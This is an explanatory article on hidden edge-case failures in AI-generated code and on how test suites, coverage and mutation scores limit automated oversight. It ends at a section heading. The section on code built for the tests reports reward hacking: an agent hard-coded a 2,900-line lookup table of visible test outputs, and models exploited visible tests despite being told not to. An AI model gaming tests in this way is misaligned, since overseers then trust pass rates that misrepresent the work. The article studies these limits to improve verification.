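# Hidden edge-case failures in AI-generated code, and how test coverage limits automated oversight

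## How generated code is checked and what a hidden edge-case failure is

Large language models write program code from a description in ordinary language, faster than people can read it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) that its code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year. Its customers say that many proposed changes now get only a skim. Developers therefore rely on automated checks, especially test suites, which are collections of small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare each output with the expected one. In *SpecBench*, a benchmark for agents that build whole software systems, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe oversight that "collapses onto a single surface", the test suite.

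Tests run a program on a finite number of inputs, while the possible inputs are usually infinite, a limit that long predates language models. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard guide to software engineering, includes this contrast in its definition of testing. Code can therefore pass every test and still go wrong on an input that nobody tried. A hidden edge-case failure is wrong behaviour on a legal but uncommon input, or an uncommon combination of inputs or features, that the checks in use do not exercise. An input is legal if the specification covers it, so that a right answer exists.

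### From specification to acceptance

Suppose a developer needs a function `is_leap(year)` for a calendar program. The specification, which states what a program must do on every allowed input, is the Gregorian calendar rule: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. A model generates one line, `return year % 4 == 0`, where the percent sign gives the remainder after division. The test suite checks three years, expecting False for 2023 and True for 2024 and 2000. The code passes all three tests but incorrectly returns True for 1900 and 2100.

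That line passes through several oversight channels before it can reach the finished product. An oversight channel is any source of evidence that somebody uses to accept or reject code, and each one shows something different.

The most basic check is the build, which shows whether the code loads and starts. `is_leap` passes this check. In larger programs, it catches a fairly small share of failures. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) classified the failures of whole generated applications and found that 17.2% prevented the application from building, loading or reaching its tests. The other 82.8% appeared only afterwards, as wrong behaviour, crashes, hangs or timeouts.

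A static analyser examines the text of a program without running it. It looks for problems such as undefined names, values of the wrong type and patterns that often cause security holes. Its rules are about code in general and don't cover the Gregorian calendar. The faulty line is well formed and has the right types, so the analyser doesn't flag it.

A test run needs something to compare the program's actual outputs with. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The oracle can be a list of expected values, as here, a reference program or a person. Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the task, since they detect failures such as crashes, which are almost always wrong. An implicit oracle would miss the 1900 error because the faulty line returns True and the program keeps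 running.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. The expected values in the example are both sound and complete for the three years they cover. The problem is entirely the developer's choice of years. A wrong program can pass its tests because no test input triggers the fault, as happens here, or because an input triggers it and the oracle accepts the wrong output.

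Model-written tests bring in more of that second risk. A language model asked for extra tests may well think of 1900, which would be a real gain. But if it works from the same mistaken rule as the code, it will write down True as the expected answer, and the suite will then confirm the bug and reject a correct program. People make such mistakes too. HumanEval, a much-used set of 164 small Python problems, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem and a reference solution for each. When *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) ran those reference solutions against a suite about 80 times larger, 21 of the 164 failed. (For five of the 21 the specification was too ambiguous to say whether an edge-case bug was to blame.)

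A model judge is a language model that a developer asks to decide whether code is correct. Most early attempts gave the model only the diff (the lines a change adds or removes), perhaps with a little surrounding code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained for its own engineers and customers. It reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole repository and run code. A judge of this kind could catch the leap-year fault without a test, since the calendar rule is common knowledge.

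Silence from a model judge is harder to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall (the share of real bugs that the reviewer flags) for precision (the share of flags that are right), because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want findings that maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

that is, the expected saving from a true finding, minus the cost of having a person check it, minus the expected damage from a false one. A bug that first matters in 2100 saves very little on this sum. A reviewer with such settings could find it and still leave it out. OpenAI's team itself warns against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

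A person then decides whether to accept the code. Anthropic runs its model reviewer on nearly every pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base), and the share that receives substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%, but the reviewer cannot approve anything. The person who decides may be looking mostly at the other channels' results. For `is_leap`, those could be a successful build, no analyser warnings, three passing tests and a review without comments.

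### Why the test for 2000 does not help

The test for 2000 cannot expose this fault, although someone skimming the three tests could think it covers the century rule because 2000 is a century year. Since 2000 is divisible by 400, the full rule gives True, and so does checking divisibility by 4 alone. Only a century year not divisible by 400 can distinguish the correct program from the faulty one, and the suite has none.

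The test for 2000 is still useful because it would catch a programmer's mistake of remembering the century exception but forgetting that years divisible by 400 are leap years, which would produce `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. A test's value depends on which wrong programs it can distinguish from the right one, and this is often hard to judge by looking at the input. Developers commonly use two measures of a suite's thoroughness. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the suite executes, and it is complete here because the function has only one line. Mutation score is the share of small, deliberately inserted faults that the suite detects.

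How much the fault matters depends on which years people enter. A program's failure rate is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which it is wrong. If every year from 1900 to 2299 is equally likely, the faulty line is wrong on three years out of 400 (1900, 2100 and 2200), a failure rate of 0.75%. If users enter only years from 1901 to 2099, the failure rate is zero. If they are entering records from an archive for 1900, the line is wrong every time.

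Professional programmers have shipped the same mistake about 1900. The spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 treated that year as a leap year, an error that "caused no harm to almost all date calculations", according to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*. Microsoft repeated the assumption in Excel so that the two programs could use the same date numbers. Excel's behavior is wrong by the calendar but correct if the requirement is to match Lotus, so the verdict depends on which specification the checker uses.

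### Two meanings of "hidden"

Benchmark designers often use "hidden tests" for tests that the model cannot see, but "visible tests" and "held-out tests" are more precise terms. Visible tests, which benchmarks often call public tests, are those that the model or the process that selects its code can see or run. Held-out tests check the same specification, but neither the model nor the selection process has access to them. The separation matters because models use whatever tests they see. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) put the full set of tests into the prompt and counted between 213 and 230 new passes, depending on the model. Adding an instruction not to use the tests barely changed the gain, which was then between 211 and 227.

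Unlike a hidden test, which is kept from the model, a hidden failure is one that the overseer cannot see with the checks in use. If the developer keeps a test for 1900 from the model and runs it before accepting the code, the test reveals the failure. If the developer shows the model all three tests and has no others, the failure stays hidden from the developer even though no test is hidden from the model. Adding a hidden test for 2028 would not reveal the failure, because the faulty line gets 2028 right.

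### Honest omissions and code built for the tests

The line `return year in (2000, 2024)` also passes all three tests, because it hard-codes the leap years they check. Its test report is identical to that of the line that only omits the century rule. Over the years 1900 to 2299, it is wrong on 95 of the 97 leap years, which is almost 24% of all years in that range, against 0.75% for the other line.

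Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast in much larger programs. Asked to build a C compiler, an agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Asked to build an SQL database, agents wrote separate code for each kind of query. One such database processed queries rather than looking up stored answers, and it passed every visible test. It passed 35% of the held-out tests because the pieces of code could not share information, and nobody had tested them together.

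Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and held-out pass rates the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means pursuing a score at the expense of the goal behind it. The name fits the lookup table but is too strong for the database, where they say the agent was not cheating deliberately. They also found that deliberate exploits were rare. The gap is still a useful number, as long as it isn't taken as a measure of intent.

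Plain omissions take several forms. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, examined 333 faulty samples from three older models and labelled some of them "Missing Corner Case". In their example, OpenAI's Codex had to write a function that decides whether a host name refers to the local machine. The code recognised `localhost` and two standard addresses but missed the machine's own network name. It also included an address that the reference solution leaves out, so the reference is incomplete too. In bug repair, the omission can be a partial fix. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), which inspected 212 commits by hand, describes patches that correct only some of the places where a function needs a change.

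Omission and test-fitting are sometimes hard to tell apart. Tambon and colleagues use the term "prompt-biased code" for code in which the model relies too heavily on an example in its instructions. In one case, Codex had to list each corner of a polygon with its two neighbours, and the instructions used a four-cornered shape as an example. The code it wrote works only for shapes with four corners. Codex may have taken a shortcut or misread the task, and it is impossible to tell which from the code alone.

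### Rare values and rare combinations

Some failures depend on one rare input value, such as the year 1900, while others occur only when several ordinary conditions are combined. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a fault that appears only when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2". A test suite can include one test with zero altitude and another with low volume but none with both. NIST's studies of real software found that one or two factors cause most failures, progressively fewer failures need three or more, and nearly all involve at most six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that roughly 40% of the failures in one web server depended on a single value and another 30% on a pair of values.

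Features combine in the same way. The visible tests for the SQL database exercised SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY (commands that fetch, link and group records) one at a time. The generated code failed on a query that needed all three to link employees to departments and then group by a department column, though any database user would consider that query routine. "Uncommon" in the definition of an edge case therefore has to cover inputs that the checks rarely exercise, even if they are common in use, as well as inputs that are rare in use.

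A test suite can also leave out a whole kind of input. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passes the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 test programs. On Zhao and colleagues' own tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible set and 83.3% of the held-out set. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid C programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The compiler accepted these programs without an error. They count as legal inputs in the sense used here because the language requires a compiler to reject them, but the torture suite checks only that valid programs produce the right output.

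How large a part do edge cases play in the mistakes that models make? Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave 865 tasks from four benchmarks to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and studied the 114 tasks that all six failed. They found four recurring patterns, which can overlap within a task:

| Pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 67 |
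| Wrong kind of problem | 45 |
| Formatting mistakes | 42 |
| Edge-case mishandling | 29 |

In one of the edge-case tasks, the program had to convert the files in a folder, and every model's code ignored files in subfolders. These counts need some care because some of the tasks were so vague that a model had to guess what the tests expected. The benchmarks' tests also caught every one of these failures, so none of them was hidden. The counts therefore show that current kinds of models make edge-case mistakes, but not how many go undetected.

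### Counting what gets through

Suppose models write 1,000 programs and 200 of them are wrong. The tests catch 180 of the wrong ones and accept the other 20. The miss rate, the share of wrong programs that a check accepts, is 20 out of 200, or 10%. If the tests also accept all 800 correct programs, 820 programs pass. The error share among accepted programs is then 20 out of 820, or about 2.4%.

The error share matters most to whoever uses the accepted code, and it depends on both the miss rate and the number of programs that were wrong at the start. At a 10% miss rate, if 600 of the 1,000 programs are wrong at the start, 460 pass and 60 of those, or 13%, are wrong. If only 20 are wrong at the start, 982 pass and two of those, or about 0.2%, are wrong.

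A test suite's miss rate also depends on which mistakes the programs contain. The three leap-year tests catch every program that wrongly treats 2000 as a common year, but miss every program that is just the line `return year % 4 == 0`. If a better model stops making the mistakes that tests catch easily but keeps making the others, the number of wrong programs falls while the miss rate rises. Older data from Tambon and colleagues are consistent with such a shift. Missing corner cases made up 5.6% of the bugs in code from CodeGen, one of the weaker models they studied, and 23.5% in code from Codex, the strongest.

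## Why more tests of the same kind stop finding failures

A computer can add thousands of test inputs in seconds to a suite that missed the century rule. How much they help depends on the program's failure rate and on where the inputs come from.

### The chance that n tests expose a fault

Take a program with failure rate q, and suppose a tester draws each input at random and independently from the distribution that defines q. One test passes with probability 1 − q. All n tests pass with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one of them fails and exposes the fault is

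1 − (1 − q)^n.

The formula assumes an oracle that rejects every wrong output.

For the leap-year line `return year % 4 == 0`, the failure probability q is 0.0075 for a year drawn at random from 1900 to 2299. Ten random years from that range miss the fault 93% of the time (0.9925^10), and 100 miss it 47% of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching it needs 398 random years. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/q, so a fault ten times rarer needs about 4,000.

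Returns diminish even in this simple case, because a test adds something only if all the earlier ones missed the failure. The first test adds 0.75 percentage points to the chance of detection, the hundredth adds 0.36 and the 398th less than 0.04. The gains never reach zero, and as long as q is above zero, enough tests will bring the chance of detection as close to 100% as the tester likes.

Independent draws can pick the same year twice. A tester who never repeated a year would need only 253 of the 400 for a 95% chance of finding a failure, and could even try them all. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), a review of the mathematics of test selection, explains that most such work allows repeats because they make the analysis easier. Allowing them makes little difference when the tests are few and the possible inputs many, as with a function of two 32-bit integers, which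 has about 18 quintillion possible inputs.

### Where the test inputs come from

If the tester draws years only from 1901 to 2099, where the leap-year line is always correct, the detection formula gives zero for every n, so even a million such tests would all pass.

Small choices in a test generator can have the same effect. Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty. A generator that picks list lengths from 1 to 100 never exposes the crash. If the tester changes the lower limit to 0, about one test in a hundred exposes it, so around 300 tests give a 95% chance of finding it.

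Hamlet and Taylor argue in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) that the right distribution of test inputs depends on the purpose of the tests. Tests that imitate everyday use are evidence of how the program will behave in that use, but they may seldom reach the inputs on which it fails. A tester looking for failures should choose unusual inputs, though passing those tests is poor evidence of how often the program will fail in everyday use.

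Everyday use is also hard to imitate. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody may know the pattern of use for a new product, that the pattern can change later, and that it differs between users. Imitating use is especially hard for a small reusable function such as `is_leap`, because its author can't know which programs will call it. Many researchers therefore draw test inputs uniformly, giving every possible input the same chance.

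Uniform random draws are also unlikely to find a fault that only a single value triggers. If a function of one 32-bit integer fails only at zero, each draw has a one in 4.3 billion chance of exposing the fault. A tester would need almost 13 billion draws for a 95% chance of finding it, but only one test if they thought to try zero.

### One chosen value against hundreds of random ones

Testers have long tried to make such choices systematic. In partition testing, they divide the possible inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and pick at least one test from each class. The calendar rule suggests four classes. Of the 400 years from 1900 to 2299, 300 are not divisible by 4, 96 are divisible by 4 but not by 100, three are divisible by 100 but not by 400, and one, 2000, is divisible by 400.

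One test from each class is certain to expose the faulty line, because the line is wrong on all three century years that are not divisible by 400. Four random years expose it 3% of the time. The general formula for partition testing multiplies the chances of passing in each class. With n₁ tests from a class with failure rate q₁, n₂ from a class with failure rate q₂, and so on, the chance of detection is

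1 − (1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × …

If every input in a class fails, the product is zero, so one test from that class is enough to find a failure. In the leap-year example, a quarter of the tests come from a class that holds 0.75% of the inputs, and that class happens to contain all the failing inputs.

Boundary value analysis picks inputs at the edges of each class. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 items or more, and the code has `quantity > 100` where it should have `quantity >= 100`. The code is wrong only for orders of exactly 100 items. If orders run from 1 to 10,000 items and all sizes are equally likely, a tester needs about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of trying 100. Partition testing hardly helps, since a random member of the class "100 or more" has a 1 in 9,901 chance of being 100. Boundary value analysis tests 100 deliberately and finds the fault. The method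 works because "more than" and "at least" are easy to confuse, and the mistake gives wrong results only at the boundary.

*Software Component Testing*, a doctoral thesis from the 1990s, measured the difference on real faults in an avionics system of about 20,000 lines. For each fault and each technique, it compared all the inputs that the technique allows with all the inputs that trigger the fault, so the results do not depend on which tests happened to be chosen. Boundary value analysis had an average detection probability of 0.79, using 13.6 tests per module. Equivalence partitioning, which takes one ordinary member of each class, reached 0.33 with 7.6 tests. Random testing needed eight tests per module to match equivalence partitioning and around 50,000 to match boundary value analysis.

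The thesis does not claim that these numbers apply to other systems. It also found that they depend heavily on how one interprets the definition of each technique. In another analysis of the same system, equivalence partitioning scored only 0.16, while boundary value analysis scored similarly in both, at 0.79 and 0.75.

Eight random tests detected 33% of the faults, but detecting 79% took 50,000. If every fault had the same failure rate, that rate would have to be about 5% for eight tests to detect 33%, and about 31 tests would then detect 79%. The actual number was more than a thousand times larger, so the faults must have had very different failure rates. Random tests found the common failures almost at once, and nearly all the remaining tests went to finding a few rare ones.

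### When random testing does as well or better

Dividing the inputs into classes does not by itself make tests much more likely to find a failure. Suppose the tester divides the 400 years by century and tests one random year from each. Three of the four centuries contain one failing year in 100, so the chance of detection is 2.970%, compared with 2.966% for four years drawn at random from the whole range.

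Duran and Ntafos surprised researchers when they published results of this sort in 1984. In their simulations, partition testing ran one test in each of 25 or 50 classes of inputs. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all of its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5%. Partition testing was only slightly better than random testing, and 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over the classes. Since random tests take no effort to design, they could easily be the better choice. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the number of tests in each and the spread of failure rates, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

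They also worked out a limit on the advantage of partition testing over random testing when a random input is equally likely to fall in any class. Partition testing does best when every input in one of the K classes fails and no other input does. One test per class is then certain to find the fault. Each random test has a 1/K chance of finding it, so K random tests succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K, which is about 63% for large K. Even a perfect division into equally likely classes therefore raises the chance of finding the fault by a factor of at most about 1.6 when both methods run K tests.

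The leap-year classes do far better than that because they are unequal. When Hamlet and Taylor changed their simulation so that random inputs seldom hit the classes with high failure rates, partition testing's advantage grew. In another experiment, with 24 seldom-hit classes and a low overall failure rate, partition testing was clearly better if each of those classes had at least a 1% chance of being one where every input fails. At 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, because most of the partition tests went to seldom-hit classes that had no failures. They concluded that partition testing's advantage comes from extra tests where failures are likely, and hardly at all from classes that behave uniformly.

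A badly chosen division can therefore be worse than none. Suppose a tester picks one year at random from each decade between 1900 and 2099, and one more from 2100 to 2299. These 21 tests expose the leap-year fault 10.9% of the time, while 21 years picked at random from the whole range expose it 14.6% of the time. The divided tests do worse because only one of them falls in the later half of the range, which contains two of the three failing years.

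Chen and colleagues give a rule that prevents such losses. If the number of tests in each class is proportional to the size of the class, partition testing is always at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. They also prove that no other way of allocating the tests guarantees this for every program. But a proportional suite may need many tests before it covers an edge case. Century years not divisible by 400, for example, make up 3/400 of the range, so their share doesn't reach one test until the suite has about 133. Chen and colleagues recommend the rule when the tester knows nothing about where failures lie, which isn't true of someone who has just read a specification with an exception in it.

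Random testing can also be faster than systematic testing. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models an ideal systematic method that picks exactly one input from each group of inputs that expose the same error, and spends a fixed amount of time on analysis for each pick. As the analysis time increases, the method takes longer to find the same number of errors, and eventually random testing finds them sooner. *STADS* (2018) describes a hypothetical hybrid of the two that is more efficient than either. Andrews, Zhang and Groce (2010) compared random unit tests with a method that runs every possible test up to a size limit. The exhaustive method was better only when a small proportion of the possible tests failed. Any method finds frequent failures quickly, so careful selection is worth the extra time mainly for rare ones.

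Most of these comparisons count failures without classifying them. In *Finding Faults*, Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues compared the faults that random tests, manual tests and user reports revealed in a set of software libraries, and concluded that the nature of the faults matters as well as their number. Two methods that find the same number of faults may find different ones, which is a reason to use both.

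### Detection levels off on TCGBench

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, measured the effect of adding more random tests to a suite. Their dataset, TCGBench, has 1,840 problems from three programming-contest sites and some 67,000 wrong submissions written by people, an average of about 37 per problem. For each problem, a language model supplied random inputs and a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, so a suite missed a fault only when none of its inputs triggered it. Suites for which a model also wrote the outputs did worse.

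On a subset of 270 recent problems, 20 tests detected 77.8% of the wrong submissions and 50 tests detected 81.1%. On the problems from AtCoder, one of the three sites, 100 tests detected 82.9%. Suites of 20 tests rejected every known wrong submission for only 12.4% of problems, and suites of 50 did so for 16.7%.

Given these numbers, the wrong programs can't all have the same failure rate. If each failed on about 7% of inputs, 20 tests would detect the observed 77.8% of them, and 50 tests would detect 97.7%. But the extra 30 tests added about three percentage points.

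Ma and colleagues explain the levelling-off by correlation between tests. They write p for the average chance that one test detects an error, and I will use r for the correlation between the detections of two tests, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always succeed or fail together. They then treat n correlated tests as a smaller number of independent ones,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

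However large n becomes, n_eff stays below 1/r. Putting 1/r into the detection formula gives an approximate ceiling on the detection rate:

1 − (1 − p)^(1/r).

For example, if p is 0.1 and r is 1/9, an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to nine independent ones, and the ceiling is 61%.

### Testing the ceiling formula

The derivation begins with the number of tests in a suite that detect an error, which averages n × p. Correlation doesn't change this average, but it multiplies the variance (the spread around the average) by about 1 + (n − 1) × r. Survey researchers divide their sample size by the same factor to find the size of an equally precise independent sample, because a thousand people from a hundred households provide less information about average income than a thousand unrelated people. The argument is a reasonable approximation up to this point.

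Ma and colleagues then assume that the chance of no test detecting anything is the same as it would be for n_eff independent tests. This step is weak because the average and variance of the number of detections do not determine how often that number is zero. They offer the step as a proof sketch within an approximate model, and a small example shows how wrong it can be.

In a hypothetical pool of wrong programs, half fail on 20% of inputs and the other half on 0.01%. The average chance p that one test detects an error is about 10%. Even independently drawn tests are correlated across this pool, because a program that has failed one test probably belongs to the half with the 20% failure rate and is therefore more likely than average to fail another. The correlation equals the variance of the failure rates divided by p × (1 − p), here 0.00999 / 0.0900, or 0.111. The formula then gives a ceiling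 of about 61%.

The true detection rate is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^n across the two halves. Since both failure rates are above zero, it approaches 100% as n grows. If the more robust half instead never failed on any input that the tests can produce, p, r and the formula's answer would barely change, but the true limit would be 50%.

| Tests | Detected if half fail on 0.01% of inputs | Detected if half never fail in tests | Formula of Ma and colleagues |
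|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 45% | 41% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 50% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 50% | 61% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 50% | 61% |

So the formula is not a true upper bound, and one cannot be calculated from p and r alone. The real ceiling is the share of wrong programs that the tests can expose at all. If the tester keeps drawing tests independently, they will eventually expose any program with a positive failure rate, however small, but never one whose failure rate is zero under the test distribution, such as `is_leap` tested on the years from 1901 to 2099.

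The correlation r also depends on which programs and tests are included. Ma and colleagues define the detection rate for a single wrong program. If the inputs for that program are drawn independently, r is zero and the ceiling disappears. A positive r can come from mixing programs with different failure rates, as in the example, or from something the tests share. If one script generates all the inputs for a problem and makes only short lists, all its tests miss any fault that only longer lists trigger.

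Their data fit either explanation. They report that detection on TCGBench rises with the logarithm of the number of tests, as their formula predicts, with ever smaller gains. A pool of programs whose failure rates range from high to extremely low also produces ever smaller gains, but without a ceiling below 100%. TCGBench probably also contains some programs with a failure rate of zero, because it includes submissions that contest sites rejected for being too slow. A program that is slow only on very large inputs will pass any number of tests with small inputs.

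For someone who can run only 50 or 100 tests, the distinction hardly matters, and the formula is a good guide. It reflects the fact that similar tests often expose the same failures, so a suite of 100 may find few more than a suite of 20. The mixed pool shows why. The first test has a 10% chance of exposing a randomly chosen wrong program. Among the wrong programs that survive ten tests, the next test exposes about 2%, and among those that survive 50, about 0.01%. Almost every wrong program still in the pool is then one that these tests can scarcely detect. The formula does not support the claim that further random tests could never find the rest. Finding them might take tens of thousands of tests per program, or the tests might be drawn from a range that contains no failures, and a flat curve can't distinguish between the two.

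When more tests stop finding failures, changing the source of the tests is usually easier than finding out why. Ma and colleagues mixed random inputs from two language models, and the mixture often did better than either model's inputs alone. On Codeforces problems, they measured the share of problems for which the tests rejected every wrong submission, averaged over suites of up to 50 tests. That share was 20% for one model, 17% for the other, and 26% for the two together.

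Inputs aimed at likely mistakes made a larger difference. Ma and colleagues also had a model analyze correct solutions and failed attempts at each problem before writing a program to generate inputs. On the AtCoder problems, 50 of the resulting tests detected 93.8% of the wrong submissions, compared with 82.9% for 100 random tests. This comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because the failed attempts given to the model came from the same contests as the submissions used to evaluate the tests. Still, Hamlet and Taylor's simulations predict this pattern, in which the gain comes from extra tests where failures are likely. They had proposed "suspicion testing", which deliberately runs more tests on routines that have a history of failure, changed late in the design, or make a programmer uneasy.

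## What code coverage measures and what it misses

Coverage tools record which parts of a program run during its tests, which helps developers find where a suite needs more tests. The tools don't need a specification or a test oracle, so they can produce a coverage figure for any program that has tests.

### Lines, branches and paths

Line coverage is the number of executable lines that the tests run at least once, divided by the number of executable lines in the program. Comments and blank lines don't count. Branch coverage applies the same division to the outcomes of decisions. An `if` has two outcomes, so a program with ten of them has 20 branches, and a suite that takes 15 of those has 75% branch coverage. The two measures come apart when an `if` has no `else`:

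```
if customer.is_member:
    price = price * 0.9
return price
```

One test with a member runs every line but takes only one of the two branches. Nobody has tried the code on a non-member.

Path coverage counts complete routes through the program. Adding a second `if` that gives a discount for large orders creates four routes. Testing a member's large order and a non-member's small order takes every branch but only two of the four paths, so these tests would miss a mistake that affects only members with small orders. Ten independent `if` statements in a row give 1,024 paths, thirty give over a billion, and a loop that can repeat any number of times gives infinitely many. Most real programs therefore can't be tested to full path coverage.

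### A rule that nobody wrote

The faulty leap-year function can also take this form:

```
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return True
    return False
```

Tests for 2023 and 2024 run all three lines of the body and take both branches and both paths. Line, branch and path coverage are all 100%, but the function still gives the wrong answer for 1900 because it has no century rule. Testers call this a fault of omission. Coverage measures the share of existing code that the tests run, so missing code doesn't affect it.

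A correct version gives a different report:

```
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 run four of these five lines (80%) and take three of the four branches (75%). They skip `return False`, and a tester trying to reach that line will find a year like 1900. The same three tests get higher coverage on the wrong program than on the right one, and a developer can find the missing test from the coverage report only if the code already contains the rule. Line coverage also depends on layout, since a single test would give 100% if the full rule were written in one `return` statement.

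Real repairs have the same problem. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) describes a change to Django, a widely used Python web framework. The task was to alter the output format of a function called `escape()`. A second function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that format before it can process web addresses, so the developers updated both. The coding agent Trae changed only `escape()`. Its repair passed every test because the developers' tests checked only the output of `escape()`. A coverage report on the lines Trae changed could not have revealed the fault, because it was in `urlize()`, which Trae had not changed.

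### Mutation score

Mutation testing is a stricter check on a test suite than code coverage. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as replacing `-` with `+` or changing a constant. Each copy is called a mutant, and the suite kills it if at least one test that passed on the original program fails on the copy. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the suite kills, excluding those that no test could kill.

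Here are five mutants of the line `return year % 4 == 0`, with the results they give for the three years in the original suite:

| Mutant returns | 2023 (expected False) | 2024 (expected True) | 2000 (expected True) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `year % 4 != 0` | True | False | False | Killed |
| `year % 5 == 0` | False | False | True | Killed |
| `year % 4 == 1` | False | False | False | Killed |
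| `year % 2 == 0` | False | True | True | Survives |
| `year % 4 <= 0` | False | True | True | Equivalent |

The last mutant behaves exactly like the original because the remainder is never negative. No test could kill it, so it isn't counted, and the score is three out of four, or 75%. No tool can recognise every such equivalent mutant, so published scores are somewhat uncertain.

The fourth mutant reveals a gap in the tests that coverage could not, since coverage was already 100%. It survives because none of the three years is even but not divisible by 4. A test that expects False for 2022 kills this mutant and raises the mutation score to 100%. The suite still misses the error for 1900 because mutants are small changes to the existing code, and none of these adds a century rule.

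The score also depends on how the changes are generated. Li and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, each with the developers' own repair and tests. They altered the correct repairs using two methods and counted the issues for which at least one altered version still passed every test. Standard mutation operators (32 fixed kinds of change) produced such versions for 50 issues. GPT-5-mini, asked to write plausible but slightly wrong repairs, produced them for 380. The model had an advantage because it could read the tests and was told to write versions likely to pass them. Some of the passing versions may also be equivalent to the correct repair, despite several filters. Still, a test suite can catch every simple change to a function and miss a more elaborate mistake in it.

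### Four conditions for exposing a fault

*ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) lists four conditions, from a textbook by Ammann and Offutt, for a test to reveal a fault. The test must reach the faulty code, the fault must make the program's state (the values it holds at that moment) wrong, the error must spread to the final state or output, and the test must observe the part that is wrong. An older version of the model had only the first three. According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), Li and Offutt added the fourth because an automated test finds nothing unless its oracle, the check that decides whether the test passes, reveals the failure.

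A function that returns the smaller of two numbers is enough to show all four:

```
def smaller(a, b):
    result = b      # should be a
    if b < a:
        result = b
    return result
```

Every call runs the faulty first line. For the inputs 3 and 3, the line sets `result` to 3, which is the correct state. For 5 and 2, it sets `result` to 2 when it should be 5, but the `if` then sets it to 2, so the output is correct. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) derives the general rule for this kind of fault: the error reaches the output only if the second number is larger than the first. For 2 and 5, for example, the function returns 5 instead of 2.

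A test suite that makes the first two calls and expects the correct values passes with 100% line, branch and path coverage. The program isn't missing any code, and the tests execute the faulty line twice.

Now suppose a test does call `smaller(2, 5)` but asserts only that the result is one of the two inputs. The function wrongly returns 5, which is one of the inputs, so the test passes. If the assertion required 2, the test would fail and expose the fault. Coverage is the same in both cases, and would be the same with no assertion at all, because the same lines run.

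Li and colleagues found a weak assertion in Django's tests for `Paginator`, which splits long lists into pages. With the correct fix, looping over a paginator produces `Page` objects. The test turned the results into a list and compared the contents, so three incorrect fixes that returned the raw data also passed.

*A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) compares measures by which conditions for detecting a fault they capture. Ordinary coverage captures only the first condition, that the faulty code runs. Checked coverage counts code only if the values it produces affect something the test oracle checks, though that check may be too loose to catch a fault. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) distinguishes weak and strong forms of mutation testing. The weak form counts a mutant as killed once its state differs from the original program's, while the strong form requires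 its output to differ.

| Measure | Code runs | State becomes wrong | Error reaches output | Oracle notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, branch or path coverage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checked coverage | Yes | Assumed | Yes | Partly |
| Weak mutation score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Strong mutation score | Yes | Yes | Yes | If a test must fail |

The last entry varies because some studies count a mutant as killed when its output differs from the original's, whether or not any assertion fails. A "yes" for mutation testing also applies only to the inserted faults. How well a suite detects real faults depends on how closely those faults resemble the mutants.

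### Do suites with higher coverage find more faults?

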